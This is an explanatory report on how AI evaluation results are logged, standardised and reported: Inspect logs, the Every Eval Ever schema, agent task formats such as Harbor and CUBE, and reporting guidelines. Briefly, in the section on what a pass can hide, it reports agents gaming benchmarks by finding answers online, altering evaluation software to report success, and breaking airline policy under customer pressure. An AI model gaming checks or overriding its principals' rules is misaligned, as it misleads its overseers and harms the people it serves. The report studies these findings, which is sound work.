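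| Version of the model | Finding out whether both evaluators tested the same one | Make evaluators test the same version |
| Prompt, scaffold, budget or provider | Seeing that the set-ups differed | Remove the difference, by running the tests again under the same conditions |

Regrading LLaMA 65B would require a log of the probabilities of the possible answers as well as the model's text, because the creators' code and EleutherAI's harness used those probabilities. Even then, regrading could not undo the small differences between the prompts.

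A complete log can also be wrong. Epoch AI requested gpt-oss from Amazon through an intermediary at low, medium and high reasoning effort, and the scores were the same each time because the setting never reached Amazon correctly. The evaluator's log would have shown "high" for a model that was not running at high effort. That entry would have passed any format check, as a mistyped blood pressure can in a clinical trial. Epoch AI found the fault by comparing results at the three settings.

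The same agent can pass a task on one attempt and fail it on the next, so scores would still depend partly on luck even under a common protocol. Evaluators can reduce that effect only by running each task several times and publishing the spread of the results.

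## How are AI evaluation logs and results being put into a common form?

Evaluators need saved logs to regrade old answers or find out why two scores differ. Most agent benchmarks report only the share of tasks passed. Kirgis and colleagues read hundreds of agents' logs and checked their findings against reports from organisations that test AI models. They concluded that a score alone can misstate an agent's ability, fail to predict its usefulness in practice, and conceal harmful actions.

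### What a pass or a fail can hide

Some agents pass a benchmark without using the skill it tests. In hacking tests, agents found the answers on blogs. On SWE-bench, agents that had to repair a program found the repaired code in its version history. Others altered the evaluation software so that it reported success.

Agents also fail for reasons unrelated to skill. In many evaluations, errors in using tools account for at least half of the failed tasks. Kirgis and colleagues cite researchers at Transluce, an AI research laboratory, who improved performance on a hacking benchmark by 10% just by installing software missing from the test environment.

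A refusal also looks the same as a failure. *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) describes unexpectedly low scores in a test on Cybench, a set of 40 hacking challenges. The researchers read some of the low-scoring logs and found that the model had declined important steps as "too dangerous" or had given up halfway. A search for words such as "sorry" caught only a few of these cases because models refuse in many ways. The distinction matters in a test of dangerous skills because a model that refuses may still have the skill.

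An accurate score can still be a poor guide to real work. Kirgis and colleagues cite a study by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, which found that the people who maintain software projects would reject nearly half of the SWE-bench solutions that pass. Scores can also hide how much harm a failure does. In one customer service test, agents charged or refunded customers more than double the correct amount, but these failures scored zero, the same as trivial mistakes.

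Kirgis and colleagues studied another customer service test, τ-Bench Airline, in which an agent has to help a simulated customer, look up bookings in a database and follow the airline's written policy. They tested 13 models on its 50 tasks and measured the share of tasks that each model would complete correctly five times out of five.

The researchers first looked for tasks that agents almost never passed and on which the more capable agents did relatively worse. They then used two language models to assess from the logs whether each failure was the agent's fault. Finally, they checked every task by hand and found faults in 25 of the 50. In nine, the answer key conflicted with the airline's policy, for example by requiring a cancellation that the policy forbade. Another eight had ambiguous instructions, and the other eight had errors in the database, the tools or the grading.

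Without the faulty tasks, the average score rose from 20.8% to 40.0%. Agents must therefore have scored under 2% on the faulty half, so removing it was bound to nearly double the average. The team had also picked out tasks partly because agents failed them, and removing such tasks would raise the average even if some were sound. However, a team at Amazon had separately flagged 24 tasks, 20 of which were among the same 25. The language models were less reliable at identifying faulty tasks. GPT-5 flagged 35, of which the manual check confirmed only 23.

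The logs also showed a difference between two models with similar overall scores, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo. In 13 of the valid tasks, the simulated customer pressed the agent to break the airline's policy. GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely as Gemini 2.5 Flash to give in and grant an improper refund, credit or upgrade.

Reading logs takes time and money. Developers may also not want to publish them, because the logs can reveal trade secrets, personal data or test answers. Kirgis and colleagues suggest removing sensitive details and giving outside evaluators controlled access. The group also wants logs from different tools to be interchangeable, so that others can repeat an analysis.

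### Inspect's log format

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI, publishes a free harness called Inspect, which writes a log every time someone runs a test. The table lists the log's fields as UK AISI's *Log Files* describes them. The example values are for the made-up science test from the first section, in which a model got 360 of 500 questions right.

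| Field | What it contains | Science test |
|---|---|---|
| version | Version of the log format | 2 |
| status | Whether the run started, succeeded or failed | success |
| eval | The task, the model and the time | Science test, model A, 1 June 2026 |
| plan | The steps of the test and the model's settings | "Answer with one letter", temperature 0 |
| results | Overall scores | 0.72 |
| stats | Tokens that the model read and wrote | 60,000 read, 10,000 written |
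| error | Details of any error that stopped the run | Empty |
| samples | Every question, with the model's answer, the correct answer and the score | 500 entries, including question 17 with a score of 1 |
| reductions | Combined scores for questions that the model attempted several times | Empty |
| tags, metadata | The evaluator's own labels and notes | "pilot" |
| log_updates | Later changes to the labels and notes, and who made them | Empty |

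The samples take up most of the file. For an agent, each sample includes the messages, the tools the agent used and what those tools returned. A log can reach several gigabytes, so Inspect normally saves it in a compressed format that takes up about an eighth of the space of plain text. A program can read the overall results, or a short summary of each sample, without opening the rest.

By default, Inspect stores the exact request to the model's provider and the exact response only for the first few calls and for calls that fail, although the evaluator can choose to keep them all. These raw requests could help trace faults like the one Epoch AI found in gpt-oss's reasoning setting, but they show only what the evaluator sent, not what an intermediary passed on.

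Evaluators sometimes need to correct a score after a run. UK AISI's *inspect_ai.log*, the reference guide to the format, explains that Inspect keeps a history of edited scores. The log can also record who changed a setting during the run, when and why. These records serve the same purpose as the links that let a reviewer trace a clinical trial result back to the nurse's reading.

Evaluators also have to decide what to do with questions that failed for technical reasons. UK AISI's *inspect log* lists one command that excludes questions from the score and another that counts them as empty attempts. Suppose 20 of the 140 questions marked wrong had failed because of a lost connection. The score would be 75% (360 of 480) if the evaluator excluded them and 72% (360 of 500) if the evaluator counted them as wrong, and a reader with the log could calculate both.

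Inspect logs all have the same fields, so analysts can reuse the same software on all of them. UK AISI's *Log Dataframes* describes functions that turn a folder of logs into tables, with options to select only successful runs or only one benchmark. Dubois and colleagues used a companion program, Inspect Scout, to collect 1,247 transcripts from four models and search them for refusals. Other organisations' tools can also read the format. Transluce's *Inspect* explains how to import the logs into Docent, the program that Kirgis and colleagues used for the airline study.

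These tools work directly only on tests run in Inspect. HELM and EleutherAI's lm-eval-harness save their results in different formats, and many published results are only numbers in a paper, with no log.

### Every Eval Ever: one record for any result

Every Eval Ever is a schema for results from any source and a public database of results in that form. It does not run tests. The project grew out of a workshop at a machine learning conference in 2024, according to IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation*. About 40 researchers gave structured feedback on the schema, and about 110 others commented informally. A field was included only if at least one existing source reported it, most contributors considered it necessary for interpreting or reusing a score, and the team expected that others could supply it.

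Each record describes one run of one model and has five blocks of information: the source, the model, the configuration, the results and, optionally, instance-level data. Suppose a university runs the science test in Inspect, and a volunteer converts the log and submits it. A shortened version of the record might look like this:

| Block | Field | Value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | schema_version | 0.2.2 | Version of the schema |
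| | evaluation_id | science-test/example-lab/model-a/1780272000 | Benchmark, model and time of the record |
| | retrieved_timestamp | 1780272000 | When the volunteer created the record, in seconds since 1970 |
| | eval_library | inspect_ai, 0.3.206 | The harness and its version |
| Source | source_type | evaluation_run | The result comes from a run, not from a paper or leaderboard |
| | source_organization_name | Example University | Who supplied the result |
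| | evaluator_relationship | third_party | The evaluator did not develop the model |
| Model | id | example-lab/model-a | Developer and model |
| | inference_platform | example-cloud | The company that ran the model |
| Configuration | temperature | 0 | Randomness of the answers |
| Results | evaluation_name | science-test | The benchmark |
| | source_data | other | The questions are private |
| | lower_is_better | false | A high score is good |
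| | score | 0.72 | The result |
| | standard_error | 0.02 | Its uncertainty |
| Instance-level data | detailed_evaluation_results | Name of a second file | Where to find the 500 single results |

The entry for whether a lower score is better prevents misreadings, since a score of 0.31 is good on a test of how often a model writes toxic text but poor on a programming test. The results block can also distinguish the kinds of perplexity that the previous section described, if the contributor names them correctly.

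The second file has one row per question. For a multiple-choice question, the row contains the question, the correct answer, the model's reply, the letter the harness extracted from it, and the score. It can also include the number of tokens, the time taken and any error. For agents, the row contains the whole exchange, including tool use. Researchers can use these rows to estimate how difficult each question is.

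Each row can also have a code calculated from the text of the question and the correct answer. Evaluators who number their questions differently can use this code to match them. But in records converted from HELM, the code depends on the whole prompt, so changing "Answer with one letter" to "Give one letter" produces a different code and the match fails.

### Converting and checking results

Batzner and colleagues wrote converters for three evaluation harnesses. The Inspect converter reads a single log, while the HELM converter has to combine several files to get the same information. The lm-eval-harness converter can produce instance-level data only if the evaluator saved the individual answers. Contributors have added converters for public leaderboards, most of which supply only overall scores, sometimes with costs.

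The converters have to interpret values as well as rename fields. Inspect may list a model under the name of the service that ran it, such as "openai/azure/gpt-4o-mini". The converter changes this to the developer's name and, if the log gives it, the exact version. lm-eval-harness records whether a higher score is better, so its converter has to reverse that value to fill in "lower_is_better".

One of these rules could introduce errors. When an lm-eval-harness file has no numerical score for a question, the converter enters a score of 0 and marks the answer as wrong. An analyst would then count a missing result as a failure, much as unmarked codes for missing ages can be read as real ages in a pooled trial. This rule conflicts with the project's general policy of leaving unknown values out.

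Before a record enters the database, a program checks that it has the required fields, that the values are of the right type and that any accompanying file is present. It warns about likely duplicates but does not reject them. Contributors can first check a record against the schema on their own computers, but the project's program makes additional checks. A maintainer then reviews the submission.

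Nobody can alter a record once the project has accepted it, because other researchers may already have used it. To fix an error, a contributor adds a new record, and the old one stays in the database with a pointer to its replacement. If the source was faulty, maintainers mark the record as retracted and give a reason. Conflicting results can both remain if both are genuine, so the database can hold both of LLaMA 65B's scores on MMLU, each labelled with its harness. When Batzner and colleagues described these rules, no dispute had yet tested them.

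The project also accepts incomplete records. Few fields are required, so a contributor who does not know the sampling temperature can leave it out. Requiring such settings would have excluded most existing results, because their sources never reported them. But a valid record may lack the information needed to compare its score with another.

### How does it compare with SDTM?

Both formats put results from many organisations into fixed fields without prescribing how to run a test. They differ most in how much they require.

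| | SDTM | Every Eval Ever |
|---|---|---|
| Maintained by | CDISC, a nonprofit | A volunteer research project |
| One record describes | One observation of one participant | One run of one model |
| Record-level data | Always included | Optional |
| Missing information | Some variables must have a value in every row | Few fields are compulsory, and some accept "unknown" |
| Vocabulary | Long lists of permitted terms | Set choices for a few fields, free text for many names |
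| Information without a field | Supplemental tables | Fields called "additional_details" |
| Automated checks | By companies and FDA | By contributors and the project |
| Required by | Regulators in the United States and Japan | Nobody |

A pooled analysis of two trials needs the individual participants' results, which the trials' SDTM files contain. Two Every Eval Ever records may contain only an average each, so combining them is closer to combining published trial reports.

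The looser vocabulary affects even simple counts. SDTM has one code for systolic blood pressure, but the list of the 25 most tested models in Every Eval Ever includes both "Claude-3.5-Sonnet" and "Claude 3.5 Sonnet", with about 600 results each. It also includes "Gemini-2.5-Pro" and "Gemini 2.5 Pro". A search for one spelling would miss the results under the other.

### What the database contains

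By 4 May 2026, the database had about 230,000 results for 22,235 models on 2,273 benchmarks, from 31 reporting formats. The number of distinct models is lower because some names are repeated, and the list also includes "Human", for people's scores. IBM Research notes that many of the benchmarks are variations on popular ones.

About 71% of the results came through alphaXiv, a website for reading and discussing research papers, and another 12% through Hugging Face. American companies' models dominate, and GPT-4o alone has more than 4,400 results. Batzner and colleagues estimate that rerunning all the tests with a mid-priced model would cost about $220,000. They assume 1,000 short questions per benchmark and leave out the extra cost of testing agents, so the actual cost could be far higher.

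Many of the results lack the information that the previous section showed to be important. Batzner and colleagues calculated how often each format filled in a field and then averaged the 31 percentages:

| Information | Average share of results that include it |
|---|---|
| Model name | 100% |
| Source of the benchmark | 96% |
| Number of samples behind the margin of error | 30% |
| Company that ran the model | 27% |
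| Temperature | 23% |
| Limit on the length of answers | 23% |

The figure for the company that ran the model is very different when every result counts equally. The company is unknown or absent in more than 98% of results, and only about 2,400 of the 230,000 include it.

The two figures differ because a few formats supply most of the data. Suppose one format has 9,900 results, none of which include the company's name, and another has 100 results, all of which do. The average over the two formats is 50%, but only 1% of the results include the name. In the real database, CocoaBench's 40 results count as much towards the 27% as the more than 160,000 results that came through alphaXiv.

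Counting results shows how many are usable, while averaging over formats is better for judging how common it is for a format to record the information at all. IBM Research mixes the two when it reports that model providers named the platform "just 2% of the time" and disclosed settings such as temperature less than 25% of the time. The first figure counts results, and the second averages formats. Most of the results also came from papers and leaderboards, so model providers are not solely responsible for the gaps.

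### What a schema can do about missing facts

A shared schema shows which details are missing from each result. An analyst can select the 2,400 results that name a provider, or leave out any result without a temperature, instead of assuming that the settings were the same. Evaluators can also use the schema to see what to record next time. The project's validator warns contributors when a result does not name the harness, so they have a chance to look for the name.

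However, a schema cannot restore a setting that the evaluator never recorded. Suppose two papers report 72% and 65% for the same model on the science test, and neither gives the prompt or the provider. Converting both to Every Eval Ever produces two valid records with those details missing, and nobody can tell from the records why the scores differ. C-Path had the same problem with its Duchenne database.

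Some values missing from the database might be recoverable, because the original evaluator may have reported them. A paper may give its scores in a table and the temperature in an appendix, and whoever copied the table may have overlooked the appendix. The evaluators may also still have their logs. In either case, someone could add a fuller record.

Even instance-level data may not explain why results differ. In the HELM rerun, the converted records showed Pythia's empty answers but not their cause, so evaluators need to keep the original logs after converting them.

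### Unresolved problems with the schema

The schema works best for tests of a single model that reads and writes text. Batzner and colleagues say that it only partly supports tests involving images or sound, groups of agents working together, or human preferences. In a preference test such as Chatbot Arena, people choose between two models' answers, and many such choices determine each model's rating. The rating depends on which other models were included, so it means little as a score for one model alone.

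The team also left analysts to deal with duplicates. If two contributors copy the same score from the same paper, the database may contain two records with different identifiers. An analyst who does not remove one will count the result twice.

The schema was still at version 0.2.2 in July 2026, when reviewers went through it field by field. EvalEval Coalition's *Review summary* lists 79 open comments and none resolved. That overstates the number of faults, since many comments are replies to others or suggestions about wording, but several describe problems that could mislead an analyst:

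- **Averages look like single results.** Global MMLU Lite tests models in several languages and also reports an average over all of them. The schema has no field that distinguishes the average from the score for one language, so a program that combines all the entries may count the average as another language. One reviewer's software has to guess which entries are averages.
- **Identifiers depend on when someone made the record.** If a contributor submits the same result again later, it gets a new identifier. Two runs with different settings have identifiers that differ only in the time, which does not show what changed.
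- **The evaluator's relationship to the model is unclear.** The permitted values are "first_party" for the developer, "third_party" for an independent evaluator and "self" for the person submitting the record. If the university had submitted its own science test results, both "third_party" and "self" would have been correct. The field also does not show whether the evaluator created the benchmark.
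- **A record can describe only one model.** Some products send easy questions to a cheap model and hard ones to a better model. The project plans to cover such systems later.

Reviewers also had not settled whether contributors should write "unknown" in every field they lack information for. The field for the company that ran the model was empty in 81% of results and "unknown" in 18%, so a program that counted missing data by looking only for empty fields would miss the 18%.

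### Who uses the format?

The EvalEval Coalition, the research group behind the project, has software that sends results from the database to Hugging Face's pages for individual models. According to the coalition's *Cross-post Every Eval Ever results to Hugging Face*, the software first checks whether the page already has a score for the same benchmark, flags any conflict, and publishes nothing until the contributor approves. So far it works for four benchmarks, including GPQA. The coalition also combines the records with descriptions of the benchmark and the model in its Evaluation Cards.

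Hugging Face requires only the benchmark, the task and the score. The settings remain in the linked Every Eval Ever record, so someone who compares two scores on a model's page without following the links could miss a difference in harness or temperature.

There are only small signs of adoption elsewhere. A proposal from Drupal, an open-source project for building websites, would base the format of its AI test results on the Every Eval Ever schema. At least one other group, OpenEval, has designed its own format. It organises its database around single test questions, each stored with the models' responses, whereas Every Eval Ever organises data by run and treats the single questions as optional.

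## Can an AI test be written once and run by any evaluator?

Inspect's logs and Every Eval Ever put results into a common form after a test has run. A task format standardizes the test itself by specifying how to describe each task, the computer the agent works on, and the scoring, so that any harness that supports the format can run the benchmark. Researchers have proposed several task formats since 2024, and a benchmark written for one usually needs converting to work with another.

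### The cost of connecting agents to benchmarks

Without a shared format, each agent needs separate software to connect it to each benchmark. Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index*, describe a format called Harbor, which by May 2026 supported 22 agents and more than 80 benchmarks. Connecting 22 agents to 80 benchmarks without it would take 22 × 80 = 1,760 pieces of software. With Harbor, each agent and each benchmark needs only one, for a total of 22 + 80 = 102.

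The saving is smaller than this arithmetic suggests, because nobody needs all 1,760 pairings. An evaluator with one agent and five benchmarks needs five connections to link them directly, but six to link them through a new shared format. The format helps that evaluator only if others have already connected the benchmarks to it. Rival formats also repeat the work. If five formats each connected the same agents and benchmarks, they would need 510 connections in total.

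Lacoste, Gontier and colleagues (2026), in *CUBE*, call this work an "integration tax". They count more than 300 benchmarks for agents, many of them little known because they are hard to set up. The set-up varies among the four popular benchmarks they compare. Some use a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system, and others use a container, a lighter package that holds a program and the files it needs.

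| Benchmark | Where the agent works | What the evaluator has to run | Tools supplied | Obstacle to running many tasks at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena | Private copies of websites, such as a forum | One virtual machine for all the tasks | Basic browser controls, which evaluators usually replace | Resetting the websites is slow |
| SWE-bench | A software project | A container for each task | A command line | Building and downloading containers overloads the disk |
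| OSWorld | A full desktop computer | A virtual machine, restored to a saved state for each task | Mouse and keyboard | Each agent needs over 20 GB of memory |
| GAIA | The live internet and a set of documents | Nothing beyond the files | None | Search services limit the number of requests |

Software that starts a fresh container for every SWE-bench task is of little use for WebArena, because WebArena's tasks share one set of websites. An evaluator who has connected an agent to both benchmarks still has to build a search tool and a document reader before the agent can attempt GAIA.

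### METR's Task Standard

METR, the nonprofit whose study of SWE-bench solutions the previous section mentioned, produced an early task format in 2024, the METR Task Standard. It groups similar tasks into families. Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether agents can count the odd numbers in a file. The family might have two tasks, one with ten numbers and one with a million. The evaluator describes both in a Python class (a block of code with a fixed structure) called TaskFamily, which contains:

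- the version of the standard
- the instructions, such as "Count the odd numbers in numbers.txt"
- a start method, which puts the file in the agent's container
- a score method, which compares the agent's answer with the correct one
- permissions, such as whether the agent can use the internet.

A program called a driver reads the class and builds the environment, so the evaluator does not have to write new set-up code for each harness. METR's *Implementation*, a guide for task writers, also calls for automated tests that submit an answer, for example a right or wrong number, and check the score it gets.

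Some tasks need more than a container, such as those in which an agent has to break out of one or train a model on specialised chips. For these, the class can request an extra virtual machine with, for example, four processors, 16 GB of memory and one graphics chip of a specified model. METR advises task authors to avoid this if they can, because such machines are harder to support and some harnesses may not run tasks that need them. A task that follows the standard may therefore not run everywhere.

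METR's *How to create a new task* recommends writing a new task instead of making meaningful changes to one that other people already have, since two groups could otherwise run different tests under one name. METR also asks authors who store their code on GitHub to keep it private, so that the tasks do not end up in the training data of future models. This makes the tasks harder for other evaluators to find and reuse.

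### METR's move to Inspect

METR ran these tasks in Vivaria, a harness it had developed in 2023. UK AISI's Inspect used a different format and different terms. A METR "task family" is roughly an Inspect "task", and a METR "task" is an Inspect "sample". METR's *Comparison with Inspect*, last updated in August 2024, mentions that UK AISI had an internal library for using Task Standard environments in Inspect. METR later wrote its own software bridge to run its old tasks in Inspect.

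METR has since moved its evaluations to Inspect but has said little about why. The home page of its old harness, *Vivaria*, recommends Inspect for new projects without giving a reason. When METR (2026) published its first major results from the new system in January, it described Inspect only as open-source and "widely-adopted".

The 2024 comparison suggests some possible reasons. Inspect could already export logs in a standard format that users could share with anyone, and it could run simple question-and-answer tests, which METR had not designed Vivaria to do. Vivaria had advantages too, including limits on an agent's time and spending. METR was already considering turning Vivaria into a tool for managing many copies of Inspect. METR's current platform does much the same job, according to its *Inspect Hawk*. An evaluator lists tasks, agents and models in one file, and the platform runs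 every combination.

Apollo Research, which also tests advanced AI models, was more explicit about its decision. Its *Apollo is adopting Inspect* argues that a framework's benefits grow as more developers use it, and that a common format makes tasks easier to share. METR's description of Inspect as widely adopted is consistent with this.

### CUBE's four layers

CUBE, short for Common Unified Benchmark Environments, is a more ambitious proposal from March 2026. Lacoste and colleagues, who work at the software company ServiceNow and ten other organisations, want authors to wrap a benchmark once so that any harness can use it for testing or training. The proposal has four layers:

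| Layer | What it standardises | Example for WebArena |
|---|---|---|
| Task | How an agent sees its surroundings, acts and gets a score | The agent opens a page and writes a post |
| Benchmark | How a harness lists, starts and monitors tasks | All the tasks use one set of websites |
| Package | How to install the benchmark and state what it needs | The package asks for a virtual machine, and the evaluator chooses where to run it |
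| Registry | How to describe the benchmark so that others can find it | An entry gives the memory required, the number of tasks and the licences |

The task layer combines two existing interfaces. It takes the idea of resetting an environment and acting in it step by step from Gym, which researchers have long used to train AI systems by trial and error. The other interface, the Model Context Protocol (MCP), lets a model find out which tools are available and use them. With MCP, an agent can start a web search and keep working while it waits for the results, which Gym's original design did not allow.

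To run the odd-numbers task, the harness would first send the benchmark a request to start it. The benchmark returns an address for a new copy of the task. The harness then calls *reset*, which puts the task in its starting state and returns what the agent can see, including the instructions. The agent requests a list of tools, which includes a command line. It calls *step* to open the file and receives the contents, a reward (so far 0) and a note that the task is not finished. Once the agent has written its answer, the harness calls *evaluate*, which checks the state of the task without taking another action and returns a reward of 1.

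Every package must also include a few sample tasks and a scripted test agent that is guaranteed to solve them. The script for the odd-numbers task would write the correct answer. If the reward does not reach 1, the author knows the package has a fault without having paid to run a language model. But the check would miss a scoring program that gave a reward of 1 for any number at all. A test that submits a wrong answer, which METR's guide suggests as an option, would catch that. CUBE's other tests check that tasks reset properly, do not interfere with one another and stay within their stated limits on memory and other resources.

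Only nine benchmarks were available as CUBE packages when Lacoste and colleagues published the proposal. They acknowledged that harness developers would hesitate to support CUBE without more benchmarks, and that benchmark authors would hesitate to write packages without harnesses to run them.

### What the rival formats standardise

The other formats overlap with CUBE but were created to meet different needs. Harbor grew out of Terminal-Bench and standardises the files that make up a task. The task's author supplies the instructions, a file specifying how to build the container, a program that tests the result and, usually, a reference solution. Harbor then runs a complete agent, such as Claude Code, inside the container. CUBE instead defines the calls an agent makes to take each action.

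Harbor gives each task its own container, so it had no way to manage services that many tasks share. Lacoste and colleagues cite this as the reason Harbor's catalogue did not include WebArena or OSWorld in March. By September, Shi and colleagues had listed OSWorld among the benchmarks with a finished or approved conversion.

OpenEnv, from Meta and Hugging Face, was designed mainly for training. AgentBeats, from the University of California, Berkeley, turns each benchmark into a "judge" agent that sends tasks to the agent under test and grades its work. The Agent Task Protocol is part of A2E, a system from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory. *An End-to-End Agent Auditing Engine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the Agent Task Protocol as an "internal software protocol", so it connects benchmarks and agents only within A2E.

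| Format | What it standardises | Size |
|---|---|---|
| CUBE | Calls for running tasks, and the packaging of benchmarks | 9 benchmarks (March 2026) |
| Harbor | The files that define a task, its container and its tests | More than 80 benchmarks (May 2026) |
| OpenEnv | Calls for acting in an environment and reading its state | More than 30 environments (March 2026) |
| AgentBeats | Messages between the judge and the agent under test | More than 250 benchmarks (March 2026) |
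| Agent Task Protocol | The task, the tools and the record of the run inside A2E | 23 benchmarks (August 2026) |

The March figures come from Lacoste and colleagues, who were promoting CUBE. The sizes are also hard to compare, because an environment in OpenEnv may be a single game, while a benchmark may contain thousands of tasks.

### Are the formats converging?

The number of formats is still growing. Wang and colleagues cited CUBE in August 2026 but defined their own protocol. They criticised Inspect because its connections to outside agents need constant maintenance and may change how those agents run, although they too were promoting a rival system.

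Evaluators nevertheless seem to be converging on a few of these formats. METR and Apollo Research have adopted Inspect. The tasks in Terminal-Bench, CompileBench and SkillsBench are written directly in Harbor's format. The chip company NVIDIA has its own training platform, NeMo Gym, but NVIDIA's *Harbor* explains how to use another NVIDIA tool to run different agents on Harbor tasks. CUBE, OpenEnv, AgentBeats and Harbor all support MCP, so they already share one way of connecting agents to tools.

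Converters also make it less important to choose a single format. The UK AI Security Institute lists Harbor benchmarks in Inspect's catalogue, and a package called inspect_harbor lets Inspect users run them. Lacoste and colleagues object that converters only move the work elsewhere and add new ways for a test to fail. But the amount of work depends on how many formats remain in use. Converting directly between every pair of formats, in both directions, would take 20 converters for five formats but only six for three.

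AI may also reduce the work of converting benchmarks. Harbor's *Adapters (Agent Guide)* contains step-by-step instructions for AI agents that do this. People still have to check the results, and Shi and colleagues trained five reviewers to do so. People and automated tools left more than 10,000 review comments on their project's conversions.

Someone then has to maintain the converted benchmarks. Inspect Evals, a collection run by Arcadia Impact, had more than 90 benchmarks in Inspect's format by September 2025. Arcadia Impact asked for $50,000 to keep the project going while it looked for more varied sources of funding.

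### Do scores change when a benchmark moves?

Shi and colleagues found that small differences in prompts, tools, default settings or scoring programs could shift a score by several points when a benchmark moved to a new harness. They therefore run the original and converted versions with the same agent, model and settings, usually three times each, and compare the average scores. The conversion passes if the averages agree within a margin consistent with their standard errors. Otherwise, the team looks for faults and tries again.

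Three runs of each version can detect only fairly large differences. Suppose the scores are 60%, 64% and 68% on the original benchmark and 56%, 60% and 64% on the converted version. The averages are 64% and 60%, each with a standard error of 2.3 points. The 4-point difference has a standard error of about 3.3 points, so chance could explain it. The conversion could therefore pass even if it had made the benchmark 4 points harder.

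Some of the comparisons also cover few tasks. The team compared 10 of 1,507 tasks for CyberGym, which tests whether agents can trigger known security flaws, and 50 of 4,326 for SimpleQA, a test of factual knowledge. For other benchmarks, the team reused versions that already existed for Terminal-Bench, so the evidence linking the original to the Harbor version comes from two separate comparisons. For QuixBugs, a set of 80 faulty programs to repair, one comparison tested the original against the Terminal-Bench version using Claude Code, and another tested the Terminal-Bench version against the Harbor version using Codex.

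Converting a benchmark can also change what it measures. Reasoning Gym is a set of computer-generated puzzles, which a model answers directly in the original version. Harbor's version lets an agent write programs to find the answers, which raises scores substantially. The team's comparison would not reveal this, because for benchmarks of this kind the team first adds the same agent to the original. Matching scores show that Harbor's version agrees with the modified original, but not that its results are comparable with those published earlier.

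A converted test can pass its checks and still be broken for some agents. GAIA2 tests agents in simulated apps where events happen while they work. The reference solutions passed all 800 of its scenarios in Harbor, and the team compared the original and converted versions using the benchmark's own agent. Reviewers later examined four of the hardest tasks and found that the converted version never triggered the events the scoring program was waiting for, so agents other than the benchmark's own ran out of time on those tasks whatever they did.

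METR's move to Inspect provides separate evidence. METR estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of task, measured by how long people take, that the model completes half the time. It ran five models on its original set of 170 tasks in both harnesses:

| Model | Time horizon in Vivaria | Time horizon in Inspect |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 minutes | 6.0 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 minutes | 59 minutes |
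| o3 | 94 minutes | 78 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 122 minutes | 164 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 270 minutes |

GPT-4o and o3 completed significantly more of the tasks in Vivaria. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the largest gap in minutes, but in the opposite direction and with very wide margins of error. METR suspects that Vivaria's scaffold, including its prompts, suited GPT-4o and o3 slightly better. If so, the change of format itself did not cause the difference.

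The differences were smaller when METR ran three of the models on an updated set of 228 tasks. GPT-4o's time horizon was 6 minutes in Vivaria and 5 in Inspect, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's was 56 and 57, and o3's was 116 and 119. METR concluded that its estimates had changed mainly because of the new tasks and random variation, and that the new harness had a relatively small effect.

### What a portable task leaves open

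Two evaluators can run the same task files and still test different things, because most formats are designed to let them choose the agent. An Inspect task comes with a default method of solving it, which users can replace. Shi and colleagues ran GPT-5.5 on Harbor-Index, a set of 82 difficult tasks from 29 benchmarks. The model passed 28.0% of the tasks in OpenAI's Codex and 19.5% in Terminus-2, a simpler scaffold. GLM 5.2 did slightly better in Terminus-2 (9.8%) than in Claude Code (8.5%), a difference of one task.

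The agent's tools can also vary. Terminus-2 gives a model only a command line, with no built-in tools for images or the web, which partly explains its lower scores. CUBE requires authors to supply default tools so that a benchmark such as GAIA is usable immediately, but evaluators can replace them, as researchers need to do when comparing web browsers for agents. Two scores from the same CUBE package may therefore come from agents with different abilities.

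A format cannot guarantee the same budget unless every harness can enforce it. In August 2024, Vivaria could stop an agent when it reached a limit on tokens, actions, cost or time, while token limits were still only planned for Inspect. An evaluator who moved a task from Vivaria to Inspect then would have had to find another way to limit tokens.

Hardware is also partly up to the evaluator. Under METR's definitions, a task that requests an extra virtual machine need not specify the processor type or operating system, and the harness then sets whatever is missing. Even a precise description may not produce identical results. FeatureBench has 200 tasks in which agents add features to software. Its reference solutions passed all 200 when Shi and colleagues ran them in ordinary containers, but only 198 on a cloud service called Modal, where one download timed out and one software library crashed.

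## What must an AI evaluation report say for others to use it?

A shared task format lets the evaluator choose the agent, its tools and often its budget, so anyone who wants to use the score has to learn those choices from the report. A schema such as Every Eval Ever has a field for each fact, and a program can check that the field contains a valid value. A reporting guideline lists what authors should explain in prose, and a reader has to judge whether they have done so.

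A program can check that a sampling temperature is a number, but it can't easily check whether a paragraph explains why a set of chemistry questions bears on the risk of a chemical attack. Prose can also be vague in ways a schema would not allow. A developer might write that it used "standard settings", which looks like disclosure but doesn't tell the reader what the settings were.

### What a checklist did for clinical trials

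Medicine's best-known reporting guideline is CONSORT (Consolidated Standards of Reporting Trials), a checklist first published in 1996. Under CONSORT, a trial report should describe, among other things, how patients were assigned to treatments and how many dropped out. CONSORT is independent of CDISC's standards, so a company can have faultless SDTM tables and still publish an article that leaves out how it assigned the patients.

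Turner, Shamseer and colleagues (2012) reviewed 50 studies, covering 16,604 trials, of whether CONSORT had improved reporting. Reporting looked better in journals that endorsed the checklist than in journals that did not on 25 of 27 measures, but the difference was statistically significant on only five. The largest gap was in describing how staff were kept from foreseeing which treatment the next patient would get. Trial reports in endorsing journals were 81% more likely to describe this adequately.

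The comparison cannot show how much of the improvement came from CONSORT, because journals that endorse a checklist may also have stricter editors. Many reports in the endorsing journals were still incomplete. AI developers may find a checklist even easier to ignore, because they publish their own model reports without an editor who can send them back.

### Official guidance for AI evaluators

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released AI 800-2, a draft guide to benchmark testing, in January 2026. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes it as voluntary guidance on choosing benchmarks, running them and reporting the results. Comments closed on 31 March. NIST does not appear to have published a final version by early December 2026, and international guidance from July refers to the draft.

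Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) cites all three parts of the draft's advice on reporting: evaluators should estimate the uncertainty of their results, share details and data, and qualify their claims. As part of sharing details and data, they should consider publishing the result for each question alongside the average. The draft also describes releasing transcripts of the model's work as an emerging practice.

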